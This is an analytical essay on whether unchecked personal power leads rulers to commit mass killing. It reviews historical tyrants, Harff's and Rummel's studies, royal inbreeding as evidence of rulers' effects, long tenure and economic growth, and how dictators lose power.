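Stalin held the party office that chose officials, and by 1929 he had defeated every rival in the leadership. He then forced peasants onto collective farms and took their grain. The resulting famine killed between five and nine million people, most of them in Ukraine, Russia and Kazakhstan. The party's Central Committee might still have removed him in 1934. According to his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, the police later arrested and shot 98 of the 139 people elected to it that year. Soviet records show about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. Within a month of Stalin's death in March 1953, his colleagues announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. This is strong evidence that much of the repression had depended on him.

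Hitler became German chancellor in January 1933 through a deal with conservative politicians who expected to control him. Two months later parliament gave him the power to make laws without it. When President Hindenburg died in 1934, Hitler took over the presidency, and nobody could lawfully dismiss him. Protest occasionally limited him. In August 1941, after a Catholic bishop had preached against the murder of disabled patients, Hitler halted the gassing of patients, although doctors went on killing them by other means. There was no protest on that scale in defense of Europe's Jews, and his regime murdered about six million of them. Foreign armies ended his rule after a war that he had started and that killed tens of millions of people.

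Pol Pot led the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that won Cambodia's civil war in April 1975. His forces emptied the cities within days. They then abolished money and closed the country to nearly all outsiders, so there was no press to report the killings and no court to hear complaints. Most historians estimate that 1.5 to 2 million of Cambodia's roughly eight million people died. Harff's range is higher, at 1.9 to 3.5 million. Pol Pot also had many of his own officials killed as suspected traitors. After repeated Cambodian attacks across the border, Vietnam invaded in late December 1978 and took the capital two weeks later, ending the regime.

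Leopold II is the closest thing to an experiment, because he ruled two countries at once under different limits. In Belgium he was a constitutional king who needed ministers and a parliament. In the Congo Free State, which other governments recognised as his in 1885, he made the law himself and never visited. His agents took hostages to force villagers to collect rubber, and killed or mutilated people who fell short. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of the loss vary from about one million to ten million, and they include deaths from disease. Missionaries and campaigners publicised the abuses, and in 1908 the Belgian parliament took the colony from him. The comparison isn't perfect, since Leopold and most Europeans of his time thought Africans counted for less than Belgians, but he could act on that belief only where his power was unchecked.

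### Are autocracies more likely to commit mass murder?

The worst cases cannot show how often unchecked rulers kill on this scale. Harff studied 126 political crises between 1955 and 1997, mostly civil wars and violent changes of regime, and asked what distinguished the 35 that led to genocide or to the mass murder of political opponents from the 91 that did not.

She measures each risk factor by its odds ratio, which compares the odds of mass killing with and without the factor. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Autocracies had about 3.5 times the odds of democracies, and most of those democracies were only partial. In her model, a country in crisis with no risk factors had a 2.8% chance of mass killing, and being an autocracy raised it to about 9%. The odds were about 2.5 times as high where the leaders believed in a cause that justified eliminating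 some category of people. With all six of her risk factors present, the chance was 90%, with a likely range of 66% to 98%.

The model correctly classified about three quarters of the crises by whether they led to mass killing. Its misses included Afghanistan in 1978, one of the four deadliest cases on the list, and Uganda under Idi Amin.

Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found that for crises that ended in mass killing, Harff had measured conditions in the year before the killing began. For the others, she had mostly measured them near the start of the crisis, so the two groups were not comparable. Reading the percentages as yearly risks would also overstate the risk about eightfold. In the model, 28% of crises led to mass killing, but fewer than 3.5% of the years that countries spent in crisis led to a new campaign of killing within a year.

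When Hazlett took every measurement from the year before the crisis, two of the six risk factors, earlier genocide in the same country and a ruling elite from an ethnic minority, no longer predicted genocide. But the odds ratio for autocracy rose from 3.4 (Harff's figure, corrected for a small arithmetical error) to about 4.6, and to about 5.8 with those two factors removed. The ratio for an exclusionary ideology also rose, to about 3.7. Hazlett was trying to forecast genocide and did not claim to have shown what causes it.

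The comparison applies only to countries already in crisis. Harff notes that partial democracies, especially poor ones, were much more likely than autocracies to fall into crisis, so their lower risk once in crisis is less of an advantage than it seems. Full democracies seldom fell into crisis. Her coding also groups institutionalized autocracies with personalist ones. It leaves out Equatorial Guinea because the country had fewer than 500,000 people, although Francisco Macías Nguema killed or drove out a large part of its population.

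The political scientist R. J. Rummel made a much broader claim, adapting Acton's line to "absolute power kills absolutely". In *Death by Government* (1994) he counted about 169 million people killed by governments between 1900 and 1987, excluding battle deaths, and attributed most of them to the least democratic regimes. He collected published estimates, good and bad, and chose figures between the highest and lowest. Critics replied that wild guesses inflate totals reached this way, because an estimate can be far too high but can't fall below zero. Rummel attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union, but historians using its archives since the 1990s have generally found far fewer. Tomislav Dulić checked the figures for communist Yugoslavia and found them badly inflated.

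Rummel's totals also depended on what he chose to count. He later added about 38 million deaths for China's famine, after deciding that Mao had knowingly let people starve, and about 50 million for colonial rule. The colonial deaths complicate his argument, because several colonial powers had elected parliaments at home. The ranking of regimes is more reliable than the numbers. Even on much lower estimates, Hitler's Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China were responsible for far more deaths than any elected government has caused among its own citizens.

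### Repression and war

Harff and Rummel compared autocracies with democracies, so their work doesn't show whether concentrating power in one person is worse than concentrating it in a party or an army. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues used a measure that grades dictatorships by how personal they are, and concluded that repression increases and respect for human rights declines as power becomes more personal. Blattman and colleagues, by contrast, say that personalist dictatorships are "not necessarily more repressive" than institutionalized ones.

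Both can be right. A ruler may need to arrest many people to take power from his party, while a party that has governed securely for decades may already run a vast secret police, as East Germany's did. It is also hard to establish what causes what, because a dictator who fears a coup has reason both to concentrate power and to jail opponents.

*Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks, 2012) compared how often different kinds of government started military disputes with other states, ranging from threats of force to full invasions. It classified dictatorships by whether insiders could hold the leader to account and whether those insiders were civilians or officers. Dictatorships where civilian insiders could do so, as in many party regimes, were no more likely overall to start disputes than democracies, while juntas and personalist regimes were more likely to. Earlier research, which Butler (2004)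 set out to extend in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, had also found personalist dictatorships more prone to conflict and single-party regimes somewhat more peaceful.

Weeks gives two explanations for the personalist rulers' behavior. First, no one around them can reliably restrain or remove a leader who is too eager to fight. Second, there is a selection effect, since the kind of man who wins that much personal power tends to be readier to use force. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so we can't tell from the pattern alone how much each contributes.

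Blattman and colleagues add a reason that doesn't depend on temperament, which is that an unchecked ruler bears fewer of the costs of a war than his people do and may keep more of what it wins. Saddam Hussein illustrates both points. He invaded Iran in 1980, starting an eight-year war that killed hundreds of thousands, then invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost, yet he stayed in power until the American invasion of 2003. Insiders don't always restrain a leader, though. Argentina's junta collectively decided to seize the Falkland Islands in 1982, an example of Weeks's finding that officers are less sceptical of force than civilians.

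### Freeing the serfs by decree

Rulers with unchecked power have also done good on a huge scale. In 1861 Tsar Alexander II of Russia signed a law that freed more than 20 million serfs, peasants whom landowners could order about, punish and sell. Five years earlier he had told the nobles of Moscow that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait until it abolished itself from below. Most landowners opposed the reform. An assembly elected by property owners, as most parliaments of the time were, would probably have blocked it or delayed it for years.

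Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018) compared provinces that had many serfs with provinces that had few, before and after emancipation. Emancipation raised farm productivity and industrial output, and peasants ate better. But the terms were harsh. Former serfs had to pay for their land in instalments over 49 years, and the state cancelled the remaining payments only in 1907. Many received less land than they had farmed before. The reform also strengthened village communes that periodically redivided the land, which reduced the gains.

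The same form of government had kept serfdom going. A tsar's law code bound peasants permanently to the land in 1649, and Catherine the Great extended serfdom in Ukraine in the 1780s. Alexander's father, Nicholas I, set up a series of secret committees on serfdom but left the problem largely unsolved. Alexander's own army completed the conquest of the north-western Caucasus in 1864 by driving out hundreds of thousands of Circassians, many of whom died.

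Elected governments have also ended slavery. Britain's parliament voted in 1833 to abolish it in most of the empire, although it compensated the owners and not the enslaved. The United States freed about four million people, but only through a civil war that killed more than 600,000. Compared with the American case, Alexander's decree is the best evidence of how quickly one person with enough power can act.

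### How a rare disaster outweighs many good rulers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a hundred unchecked rulers each govern a country for ten years, and researchers know how many more or fewer people died under each ruler than would have died under an ordinary elected government.

| Number of rulers | Lives saved or lost under each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 saved | +900,000 |
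| 9 | 100,000 lost | −900,000 |
| 1 | 10,000,000 lost | −10,000,000 |
| All 100 | 100,000 lost on average | −10,000,000 |

Ninety of the 100 rulers did mild good, so the typical ruler was better than an elected government. Yet the average was a loss of 100,000 lives per ruler, ten times what the typical one saved. The good done by the ninety exactly offsets the harm done by the nine moderately bad rulers, so the average loss comes entirely from the one disastrous ruler.

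A random sample of twenty of these rulers has an 80% chance of leaving out the disaster, and on average such a sample would wrongly suggest that unchecked rulers make no difference. A larger sample would help, but there have been only a few disasters on this scale, so their true frequency is very uncertain. If the worst case occurred once in fifty rulers, the average loss would be about 200,000 lives per ruler, and if it occurred once in five hundred, about 20,000.

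The result depends on the very large benefits that the table leaves out. One ruler in a hundred who saved ten million lives would bring the average back to zero. The emancipation of the serfs and the fall in China's death rate show that such benefits do happen. But elected governments have produced comparable benefits in public health and in abolishing slavery, so only part of a great reformer's achievement counts as an advantage of unchecked rule. Elected governments have no comparable record of killing their own citizens by the million. Their worst acts fell mostly on people without a vote, in colonies and in foreign wars, and a fair comparison has to subtract those deaths from the autocrats' excess.

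## Rulers who got power by birth

Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot all fought rivals for years before they ruled a country. People who win such contests are probably more ruthless than most, so these men's crimes may have come as much from the ruthlessness that helped them win as from the power they held.

Hereditary monarchs help to separate the two, because most of them came to power by accident of birth. Leopold II and Alexander II did not have to defeat anyone to become king and tsar. Such rulers are the closest historical match to a person whom others pick for emulation, but the match is loose. Heirs came from a few unusual families and were not chosen for good character, whereas a committee would look for it. They also grew up among servants and courtiers, knowing that they would rule.

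Some heirs still had to fight for the throne. Until about 1600, Ottoman princes often went to war with each other over it, and when Mehmed III became sultan in 1595 he had nineteen of his brothers killed. The dynasty later passed the throne to its eldest male and confined the other princes to the palace. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) covers monarchs of 13 European states, including the Ottoman Empire, between about 1000 and 1800. *Supplement to History's Masters* reports that, where the manner of succession could be established, 77% of these rulers were children or siblings of the previous monarch.

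### Using inbreeding to isolate the ruler's effect

Ottinger and Voigtländer started from grades that Frederick Adams Woods, a biology lecturer at MIT, published in 1913. Woods read reference works and national histories and graded each ruler as capable, incapable or in between. He gave each reign a similar grade for how the state had fared, covering its finances, trade, army, territory, and law and order. In the 339 reigns with both grades, Woods rated 123 rulers capable and 128 incapable. States did much better under the capable rulers.

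This could easily be an illusion, because a historian who knows that a kingdom flourished may conclude that its king was clever. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore added two outcomes that did not depend on Woods's opinion, the changes in a state's territory and urban population during each reign. They also used royal family trees to find something that made some rulers less able than others for reasons unconnected with the state of the country.

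European dynasties married their relatives for centuries. The coefficient of inbreeding is the chance, in per cent, that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 for a child of first cousins, 12.5 for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25 for a child of a brother and sister. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, had a coefficient of 25.36 because their ancestors had also married relatives. He did not speak until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, who reigned from 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9. Woods thought him efficient and just, and the country prospered.

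A comparison of all the rulers with known family trees works in three steps.

1. A ruler one standard deviation more inbred than average scored about 0.31 standard deviations lower on ability.
2. The same increase in inbreeding went with a fall of about 0.25 standard deviations in Woods's mark for the state.
3. If inbreeding harmed states only by making rulers less able, dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of ability: 0.253 ÷ 0.314 = 0.81.

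The same method gives these results for each outcome:

| Outcome during the reign | Ruler one standard deviation more inbred | Ruler one standard deviation more able |
|---|---|---|
| Woods's mark for the state | −0.25 standard deviations | +0.81 standard deviations |
| Territory | −5% | +16% |
| People living in cities | −4% | +14% |

One standard deviation of ability is slightly less than the step from "incapable" to "in between" on Woods's scale, so these are large effects for a single reign.

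The division in step 3 would mislead if inbreeding were related to a state's fortunes other than through the ruler's ability. For instance, a failing dynasty might have married its cousins to keep its lands. Ottinger and Voigtländer found that a state's past performance did not predict the ability of its next ruler. They got similar results when they counted only the inbreeding that came from marriages before the parents' own. They asked six historians of European monarchy whether royal families knew that inbreeding could harm their children's health or abilities, and none had seen any evidence that they did. Inbred rulers also seem to have been less emotionally stable, which may account for about a quarter of the damage.

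The result is more convincing because Woods expected the opposite. *A Study in Heredity*, the Spectator's 1906 review of his earlier work, noted that he rejected the theory that intermarriage had caused royal lines to decline. He thought marriages within successful dynasties produced better rulers.

The evidence is strongest for Woods's mark and weakest for urban population. Ottinger and Voigtländer shuffled the inbreeding figures among rulers of the same state a thousand times. None of the shuffles produced an effect on Woods's mark as large as the one in the real data, but 2% did for territory and about 11% did for urban population.

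### Where parliaments could stop the king

Ottinger and Voigtländer then asked whether ability mattered less when others could block the monarch. They rated the limits on each monarch on Polity's seven-point scale and counted a ruler as constrained if the average score from ten to five years before the reign was above 4. Among the other rulers, one standard deviation more ability added about 14% to territory and 16% to urban population. Among constrained rulers, the estimated effects were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In England, the link between a monarch's ability and the country's fortunes was strong before 1600 and vanished afterwards, as parliament gained power.

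The published abstract reports that ability no longer mattered where parliaments checked the monarch, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that ability mattered elsewhere. Only about 5% of reigns, roughly fifteen, count as constrained. In a simpler comparison that did not use inbreeding, ability was correlated with urban growth at least as strongly under constrained monarchs as under others.

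Ottinger and Voigtländer used a second measure, based on more reigns: the share of years in which a parliament met. They found that the effect of ability disappeared once parliament met in about half of all years, as it did in roughly a quarter of reigns.

Their unconstrained group also includes many kings whom nobles or assemblies could sometimes block, so not everyone in it had near-unchecked power. Still, the result fits the evidence from modern autocrats that a ruler's personal qualities matter more when nobody can overrule him. A parliament limits the harm a foolish king can do, but it also limits what a brilliant king can achieve.

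### An able ruler is not necessarily a good one

The study measures how clever and competent monarchs were, but does not directly measure how kind or honest they were. Woods wrote that he had left moral traits out of his 1913 grades "as far as possible".

Subjects probably gained something from an able monarch. Ottinger and Voigtländer split Woods's overall mark into its parts and found that living conditions, farming, trade, and law and order all improved more under abler rulers. In six states with yearly income estimates, a ruler one standard deviation abler added about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, nearly doubling the average rate. Able monarchs also fought fewer foreign wars and lost fewer of their battles. The effect on public liberty, which covered serfdom and the persecution of minorities, was smaller and only weakly significant.

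Other gains were losses for someone else. Able rulers' urban populations rose because they took territory with cities in it and lost less of their own, not because their existing cities grew noticeably faster. Frederick the Great of Prussia, one of the ablest kings in Europe, invaded the Austrian province of Silesia within months of inheriting the throne, so a Prussian had far more reason than an Austrian to think him an excellent ruler.

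### Grading royal morals

In *Mental and Moral Heredity in Royalty* (Woods, 1906), Woods had rated members of royal families for their morals as well as their intellect. He sorted about 700 royals and their aristocratic relatives into ten classes of intellect, based on the adjectives that biographers and historians had applied to them (Asdell, 1948). In *Popular Science Monthly*, he admitted that moral qualities were harder to analyse, partly because children of good parents also tend to have better surroundings, but he still believed that heredity mattered more than upbringing.

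The psychologist Edward Thorndike had the grading repeated for *The Relation between Intellect and Morality in Rulers* (1936). Ottinger and Voigtländer recount that his student Edith Osburn read about some 400 of Woods's subjects over roughly eight weeks, then read everything again. Five other assistants graded the same people independently. The grades for intellect agreed closely, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82.

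Woods and Thorndike both concluded that the more intelligent royals also tended to be more moral. This would help anyone choosing a person to emulate, because intelligence is much easier to test than decency. But Thorndike himself had found in 1920 that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on unrelated ones, an effect he called a halo. Someone reading an admiring biography of a king could easily rate him highly for both intellect and morals in the same way.

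Agreement between graders is also weak evidence that they were right, because Osburn read the same six biographical dictionaries as Woods. When Ottinger and Voigtländer's main assistant graded rulers from online encyclopedias instead, the correlation with Woods's grades for ability was only about 0.5. The assistant and Woods reached opposite verdicts on 20 of the 171 rulers. One was Peter III of Russia, whom Woods called "weak, dissolute, violent" and whom later historians have treated more kindly. Much of Peter's bad reputation comes from the memoirs of his wife, Catherine the Great, who had overthrown him and needed to justify it.

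Woods and Thorndike were both eugenicists. McCann and Fiorito's study of Woods's career describes him as a prominent voice on heredity and an early advocate of making history a quantitative science. A grader who expects good and bad character to run in families may well see that pattern in the people he grades.

Even perfect moral grades would not settle the question of selection, because both men compared royals with other royals. They would have had to compare kings with similar people who had no power to learn what power does to people who never sought it, and with rulers who had fought for the job to learn what selection does.

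### Roman emperors, adopted and born

Ancient Rome seems to offer a cleaner test, because some emperors adopted their successors while others left power to their sons. Machiavelli argued in his *Discourses on Livy* that the emperors who inherited were all bad except Titus, and the adopted ones were all good. His best evidence was the run of emperors from Nerva to Marcus Aurelius, in which each adopted the next. Marcus left the empire to his son Commodus, who executed senators, fought as a gladiator and was murdered by conspirators.

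The full list is less clear-cut. This table covers every emperor up to AD 217 who succeeded as the adopted or natural son of an emperor, except two who never ruled alone.

| Emperor | Tie to an earlier emperor | Age on taking power | Reputation among ancient historians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiberius | Adopted at 44 | 54 | Bad |
| Nero | Adopted at 12 | 16 | Bad |
| Titus | Son | 39 | Good |
| Domitian | Son | 29 | Bad |
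| Trajan | Adopted at 44 | 44 | Good |
| Hadrian | Adopted at 41 | 41 | Mostly good |
| Antoninus Pius | Adopted at 51 | 51 | Good |
| Marcus Aurelius | Adopted at 16 | 39 | Good |
| Commodus | Son | 18 | Bad |
| Caracalla | Son | 22 | Bad |

Four of the six adopted emperors have good reputations, compared with one of the four natural sons. If adoption made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 26% of the time.

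Age at accession separates them better. All four who took power before 30 have bad reputations, while five of the six who took power later have good ones. Chance would produce that split only about 2% of the time, but this figure overstates the evidence because the test was chosen after the pattern was noticed. Choosing an adult whose conduct others have already seen may matter more than whether the heir is a relative. But Tiberius was a proven general of 54 when he took power, and Tacitus portrays the later part of his reign as a terror.

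Roman emperors who adopted their successors were not deliberately searching for the best man either. None of the four who did so between 97 and 138 had a living son. Nerva adopted Trajan, who commanded a large army, soon after Nerva's own guards mutinied. Trajan's adoption of Hadrian became public only as Trajan was dying, and some Romans suspected that Trajan's wife had invented it.

The reputations mostly come from senators or writers close to them, who judged emperors largely by how they treated the Senate. The Jews of Judaea, for example, had reason to judge Hadrian differently. His army crushed a revolt there in the 130s, and the historian Cassius Dio put the number of Jews killed at 580,000. The figure may be too high, but the destruction was enormous. Dio, who knew Commodus's reign at first hand, wrote that Commodus was not wicked by nature but simple and cowardly, and that his companions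 led him into cruelty.

### How much selection can explain

Selection probably explains part of the difference between the worst modern dictators and most kings. Hereditary monarchs still governed several countries after 1955, including Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Morocco, but none was responsible for any of the 37 campaigns of mass killing on Harff's list. The closest case is Burundi, where the king was losing control when the killing began in 1965.

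Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017, cited in Ottinger and Voigtländer) found that where limits on rulers were weak, economies had grown faster under hereditary leaders than under others since 1875. They suggest that a ruler who expects his family to inherit takes a longer view, much as Olson's theory predicts. Jones and Olken compared autocrats who had seized power with those who had not, but their results were inconclusive.

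Kings had other advantages, however. A ruler whose claim everyone accepts has fewer rivals to fear, and some of the surviving kingdoms were small and rich in oil. Besley and Reynal-Querol's result is also a correlation, so it can't show that hereditary rule caused the faster growth.

Selection through a struggle for power explains much less about the terrible acts of rulers who never fought for their thrones. Ivan the Terrible inherited Moscow at the age of three, and in 1570 his men killed thousands of his own subjects in Novgorod because he suspected the city of treason. The Qianlong emperor of China took the throne in 1735 because his father had secretly chosen him from among his sons. Many historians count him among China's ablest rulers. In the 1750s he ordered his generals to exterminate the Dzungars, a people of perhaps 600,000 in Central Asia, and war, massacre and smallpox killed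 most of them. Leopold II of Belgium is a mixed case because he inherited his throne but schemed for years to get a colony.

Avoiding people who crave power would therefore lower the risk of a disastrous ruler, though these records are too sparse to show by how much. A committee could also look for kindness, which royal succession never did. But it would have to judge candidates who had never been able to be cruel without consequences. Qianlong's father had the same difficulty, even though he had watched his son grow up.

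## Time in office, and how rule ends

Qianlong reigned for sixty years, and historians who rank him among China's ablest rulers are mostly judging the first forty. From the mid-1770s he relied on Heshen, a young officer of his guard who took bribes on an enormous scale. In 1796 Qianlong handed the throne to a son, having vowed not to reign longer than his grandfather, but he kept making the important decisions until he died in 1799. Within days the son arrested Heshen, and soon afterwards ordered him to kill himself.

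Qianlong's reign looks like a good example of the corruption effect, except that he ordered the extermination of the Dzungars during the years historians admire. The quality of his government clearly declined with time, but that is different from becoming a worse person. Acton was writing about morals, but most of the evidence on long-serving rulers is about how well they govern.

### Why bad news stops reaching a ruler

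The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma. A ruler who can punish anyone hears praise from everyone, because critics have good reason to keep quiet. He therefore can't tell his supporters from people waiting for a chance to overthrow him. He can frighten people more, or buy their loyalty with jobs and money. Both take resources, and more fear makes the praise even less informative.

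Ceaușescu ran into this problem in Romania. On 21 December 1989, as protests spread from the city of Timișoara, he called a mass rally in Bucharest to show how much support he had. The crowd began jeering during his speech. He fled by helicopter the next day, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day.

*The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) applies the same idea to economic policy. Ministers hide figures that might reflect badly on them or on the ruler's plans, as Chinese officials did with poor harvests. The ruler knows that people flatter him, so he stops trusting anyone and has no sound basis for decisions. Many dictators begin as the leader of a team and later replace their independent colleagues with relatives. Each replacement leaves fewer people who could correct the ruler, so the problem should grow with time even if his character never changes.

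### Able advisers are dangerous

A ruler also has a reason to avoid competent people. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, modelled a ruler who fears that his chief adviser will betray him. In their model, an able adviser is more dangerous because he is better at judging which plots are likely to succeed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all plots are strong and would succeed 80% of the time with the adviser's help, while the other half would succeed only 10% of the time. The adviser will die if a plot fails, so he joins only if the odds are better than even. An able adviser can tell which plots are strong and joins those. A mediocre adviser can't tell them apart, so he gives every plot a 45% chance and stays loyal.

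With the able adviser, the ruler loses power in 40% of plots. If plotters appear once every fifty years on average, that adds 0.8 percentage points to his yearly risk, and good advice may well be worth that risk. If they appear every five years, it adds 8 points. Egorov and Sonin reach a similar conclusion, that weak and vulnerable dictators are the most likely to hire loyal mediocrities. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called the work a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates. Theorists are still extending it. Gehlbach, one of the economists behind *The Personalist Penalty*, has described a new model in which the ruler's right-hand man can try to take his place through a coup.

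Stalin's treatment of his army fits the model fairly well. In 1937 and 1938 his police killed three of the Soviet Union's five marshals and thousands of other officers. Kliment Voroshilov, an old companion of modest ability, stayed in charge of defence. The army then lost more than 100,000 men in a war against much smaller Finland, though the purge was not the only reason. Stalin replaced Voroshilov in 1940, and after Germany invaded he promoted abler generals, above all Georgy Zhukov. In 1946, with the war won, he sent Zhukov to a provincial command. He tolerated able generals while a foreign army threatened him more than they did.

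### Growth under long-serving rulers

If these problems build up over time, economies should do worse the longer a ruler stays. Papaioannou and van Zanden tested this on 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009, where 40 leaders stayed for more than twenty years and 12 for more than thirty. They compared how long the ruler had been in office each year with that year's growth in income per person. They accounted for differences between countries, worldwide booms and slumps, and each country's initial income, investment, trade, population growth and schooling.

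Each extra year in office went with about 0.13 percentage points less annual growth. After twenty years the loss would be 2.6 points a year, in a region where average growth was only 1.56%. They also tried a version in which the harm grows with the square of the years in office, and it fitted the data about as well. The two versions imply quite different careers:

| Years in office | Growth lost if the harm builds steadily (points a year) | Growth lost if it builds with the square of the years |
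|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Which column is right matters for deciding how long to let a ruler stay, but it can't be determined from the data because the two measures rise together too closely for one regression to separate them.

The result held up in several checks. The loss was somewhat smaller, at 0.09 points for each extra year, with Latin American countries added or with five-year averages. It was also similar before and after the wave of African elections in the early 1990s. Inflation rose with years in office, and Polity scores fell by about one point over 20 to 25 years.

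But the pattern didn't appear everywhere. Papaioannou and van Zanden found no effect of years in office on growth in oil-producing countries, where the price of oil matters more than anything a ruler does. They also found none in older states such as Egypt and Ethiopia, perhaps because those countries had institutions that could restrain a ruler. The effect was strongest in single-party regimes, which seems to contradict Blattman and colleagues' finding that personalist rule is the harmful kind. However, many African rulers, including Mobutu, had created their own ruling parties, which could not have removed them.

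The study's assumption that years in office are unrelated to the other causes of growth isn't quite true, because rulers last longer when the economy does well. This should make long-serving rulers look better than they are, so it can't explain why they looked worse. A civil war or a collapse in the price of a country's main export late in a reign is a more serious problem, because the method would count the damage as an effect of the ruler's years in office.

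Papaioannou and van Zanden also plot four long reigns, those of Houphouët-Boigny, Mobutu, Gaddafi and Mugabe, in which income rose at first and then fell. These are weaker evidence than the regression, because a ruler whose economy collapsed in his second year would probably not have lasted long enough to become an example. Long reigns therefore tend to have good beginnings whether or not rulers get worse over time.

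### Did the rulers themselves change?

In the published version of the study, Papaioannou and van Zanden (2014) attribute the decline partly to the dictator's dilemma and partly to the "winner effect", in which winning and holding power changes a person's personality. They had no measure of personality, so they couldn't tell from growth figures how much each contributed. A ruler who has become arrogant and one whose ministers lie to him could adopt equally bad economic policies.

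Between 1983 and 1987, in Robert Mugabe's first decade in power, his soldiers killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, perhaps as many as 20,000. He is still probably the best-known supposed example of a good leader ruined by power. He greatly expanded schooling and health care in Zimbabwe during that decade, and foreign admirers took little notice of the killings at the time. In the 2000s he oversaw land seizures and hyperinflation, and people who date his decline to about 2000 are mostly describing the economy.

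Augustus, by contrast, became much milder once he had no rivals left. When he was a young man fighting for control of Rome, he and his allies published lists of citizens whom anyone could kill for a reward, and hundreds of senators died. In his case too, it is hard to tell whether his character changed or he simply had fewer people to fear.

### What happened when long-serving rulers died

Jones and Olken also checked whether a leader's age or time in office predicted how growth changed after his death. If rulers get worse with time, growth should improve most after the deaths of those who had served longest. They found no such pattern, either among leaders in general or among autocrats. They report this in one sentence, without the figures, so readers cannot tell how close the result came to statistical significance.

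It may have missed a real effect. If Papaioannou and van Zanden are right, growth should recover by about 0.13 points for each year the dead ruler had served. Noise alone shifts growth by about 3.8 points across a death. If time in office varied as much among the 57 dead leaders as it did in Africa and the Near East, where the standard deviation was 8.4 years, the standard error of the estimated recovery would be roughly

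3.8 ÷ (8.4 × √57) = 0.06

An effect of 0.13 is about twice its standard error, so the test would miss it about four times in ten. The true chance is probably higher, because the 57 leaders include some from Europe and other places where Papaioannou and van Zanden would not expect the effect.

The two studies also look at different successions. Papaioannou and van Zanden restart the count of years in office at one whenever a new ruler takes over, whether after an election, a coup or a death. After a natural death, the new ruler is often the old one's deputy or son and keeps the same ministers. If long rule fills a government with flatterers, replacing only the ruler may not bring much recovery within five years.

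Long-serving rulers may also have been different from the start. In an article on leader turnover, Treisman finds that reformist autocrats tend either to democratize or to lose power fairly quickly, so few of those who last are reformers. He also finds that autocrats attempt less after their first year. If reformers are better for growth, long reigns would look worse even if no ruler got worse in office. But in that case, replacing a long-serving ruler should still have raised growth, so the null result from the deaths is about as much evidence against this explanation as against corruption.

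### The case for long rule

Some economists expect the opposite pattern. Olson's settled bandit takes better care of the economy if he expects to keep taxing it, and investors may come to trust a ruler who has left their property alone for ten years. Jones and Olken cite Clague and colleagues (1996), who found that property and contract rights tend to improve the longer an autocrat has been in power.

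The disagreement is partly about which years to count. Olson's argument concerns the years a ruler still expects to have in power, and a 45-year-old in his fifth year can expect many more than an 80-year-old in his thirty-fifth. Papaioannou and van Zanden use Olson's reasoning to predict that an ageing dictator will go back to plundering. Jones and Olken did not detect an effect of age, which counts against this prediction, although their test had limited statistical power here too. Kings can hand their country to their children, which may be why monarchies did not show the extra harm found in single-party states.

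A ruler could therefore improve for some years and then get worse. Papaioannou and van Zanden expected a similar pattern, with a moderately good start followed by decline. The evidence is better for the decline than for the improvement, and in both cases it comes mostly from poor countries with young governments.

### Who removes dictators

Most reigns are too short to show the effects of long rule. In Papaioannou and van Zanden's data, about 89% of rulers survived from each year to the next. At that rate, 31% would last at least ten years, 10% at least twenty and 3% at least thirty.

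Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, studied how dictators lost power in the decades after the Second World War. Of 303 who lost it by unconstitutional means, insiders such as army officers and members of the government removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings overthrew 11%, and another 10% stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 7%, and foreign powers removed 5%. These figures exclude dictators who died naturally or left under their regime's own rules.

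Svolik explains why insiders don't remove more of these rulers. A dictator usually starts out sharing power with allies, who can hold him to that arrangement only by threatening a coup. They often can't tell whether he is breaking it, and a failed coup could get them killed. If they let him get away with a small grab for power, the next one is easier. Most rulers who try to build power this way fail, but a few become so strong that their allies can no longer threaten them, as Stalin did in the 1930s. A ruler this strong is likely to stay in power until he dies or a foreign army removes him.

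### Giving way by choice or by mistake

Some dictatorships end in democracy, and several theories hold that rulers choose this. They might share power to head off a revolution, to persuade citizens to fight a war, or to settle a conflict that neither side can win. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined 316 episodes of democratization since 1800, using eight definitions of democratization. For each episode, he summarized historians' accounts, then judged on a five-point scale how well each theory fitted and whether the rulers' mistakes had contributed.

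At least one theory of deliberate choice probably fitted 22–39% of the episodes, depending on the definition. The theory that fitted most often was compromise between deadlocked groups, which probably fitted 12–24%. Mistakes by the rulers probably contributed to 67–85%.

Treisman counts a choice as a mistake if another available choice would have had a better expected result for the ruler, given the real odds. A reasonable decision based on bad information can therefore count. Augusto Pinochet overestimated his popularity when he held a referendum in 1988 on whether he should stay in power. He lost by about 56% to 44% and tried to get emergency powers that night, but the other military commanders refused. Leopoldo Galtieri invaded the Falklands expecting to win, and his fellow generals forced him out within days of Argentina's surrender. Gorbachev made concessions that he hoped would strengthen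 the Soviet system.

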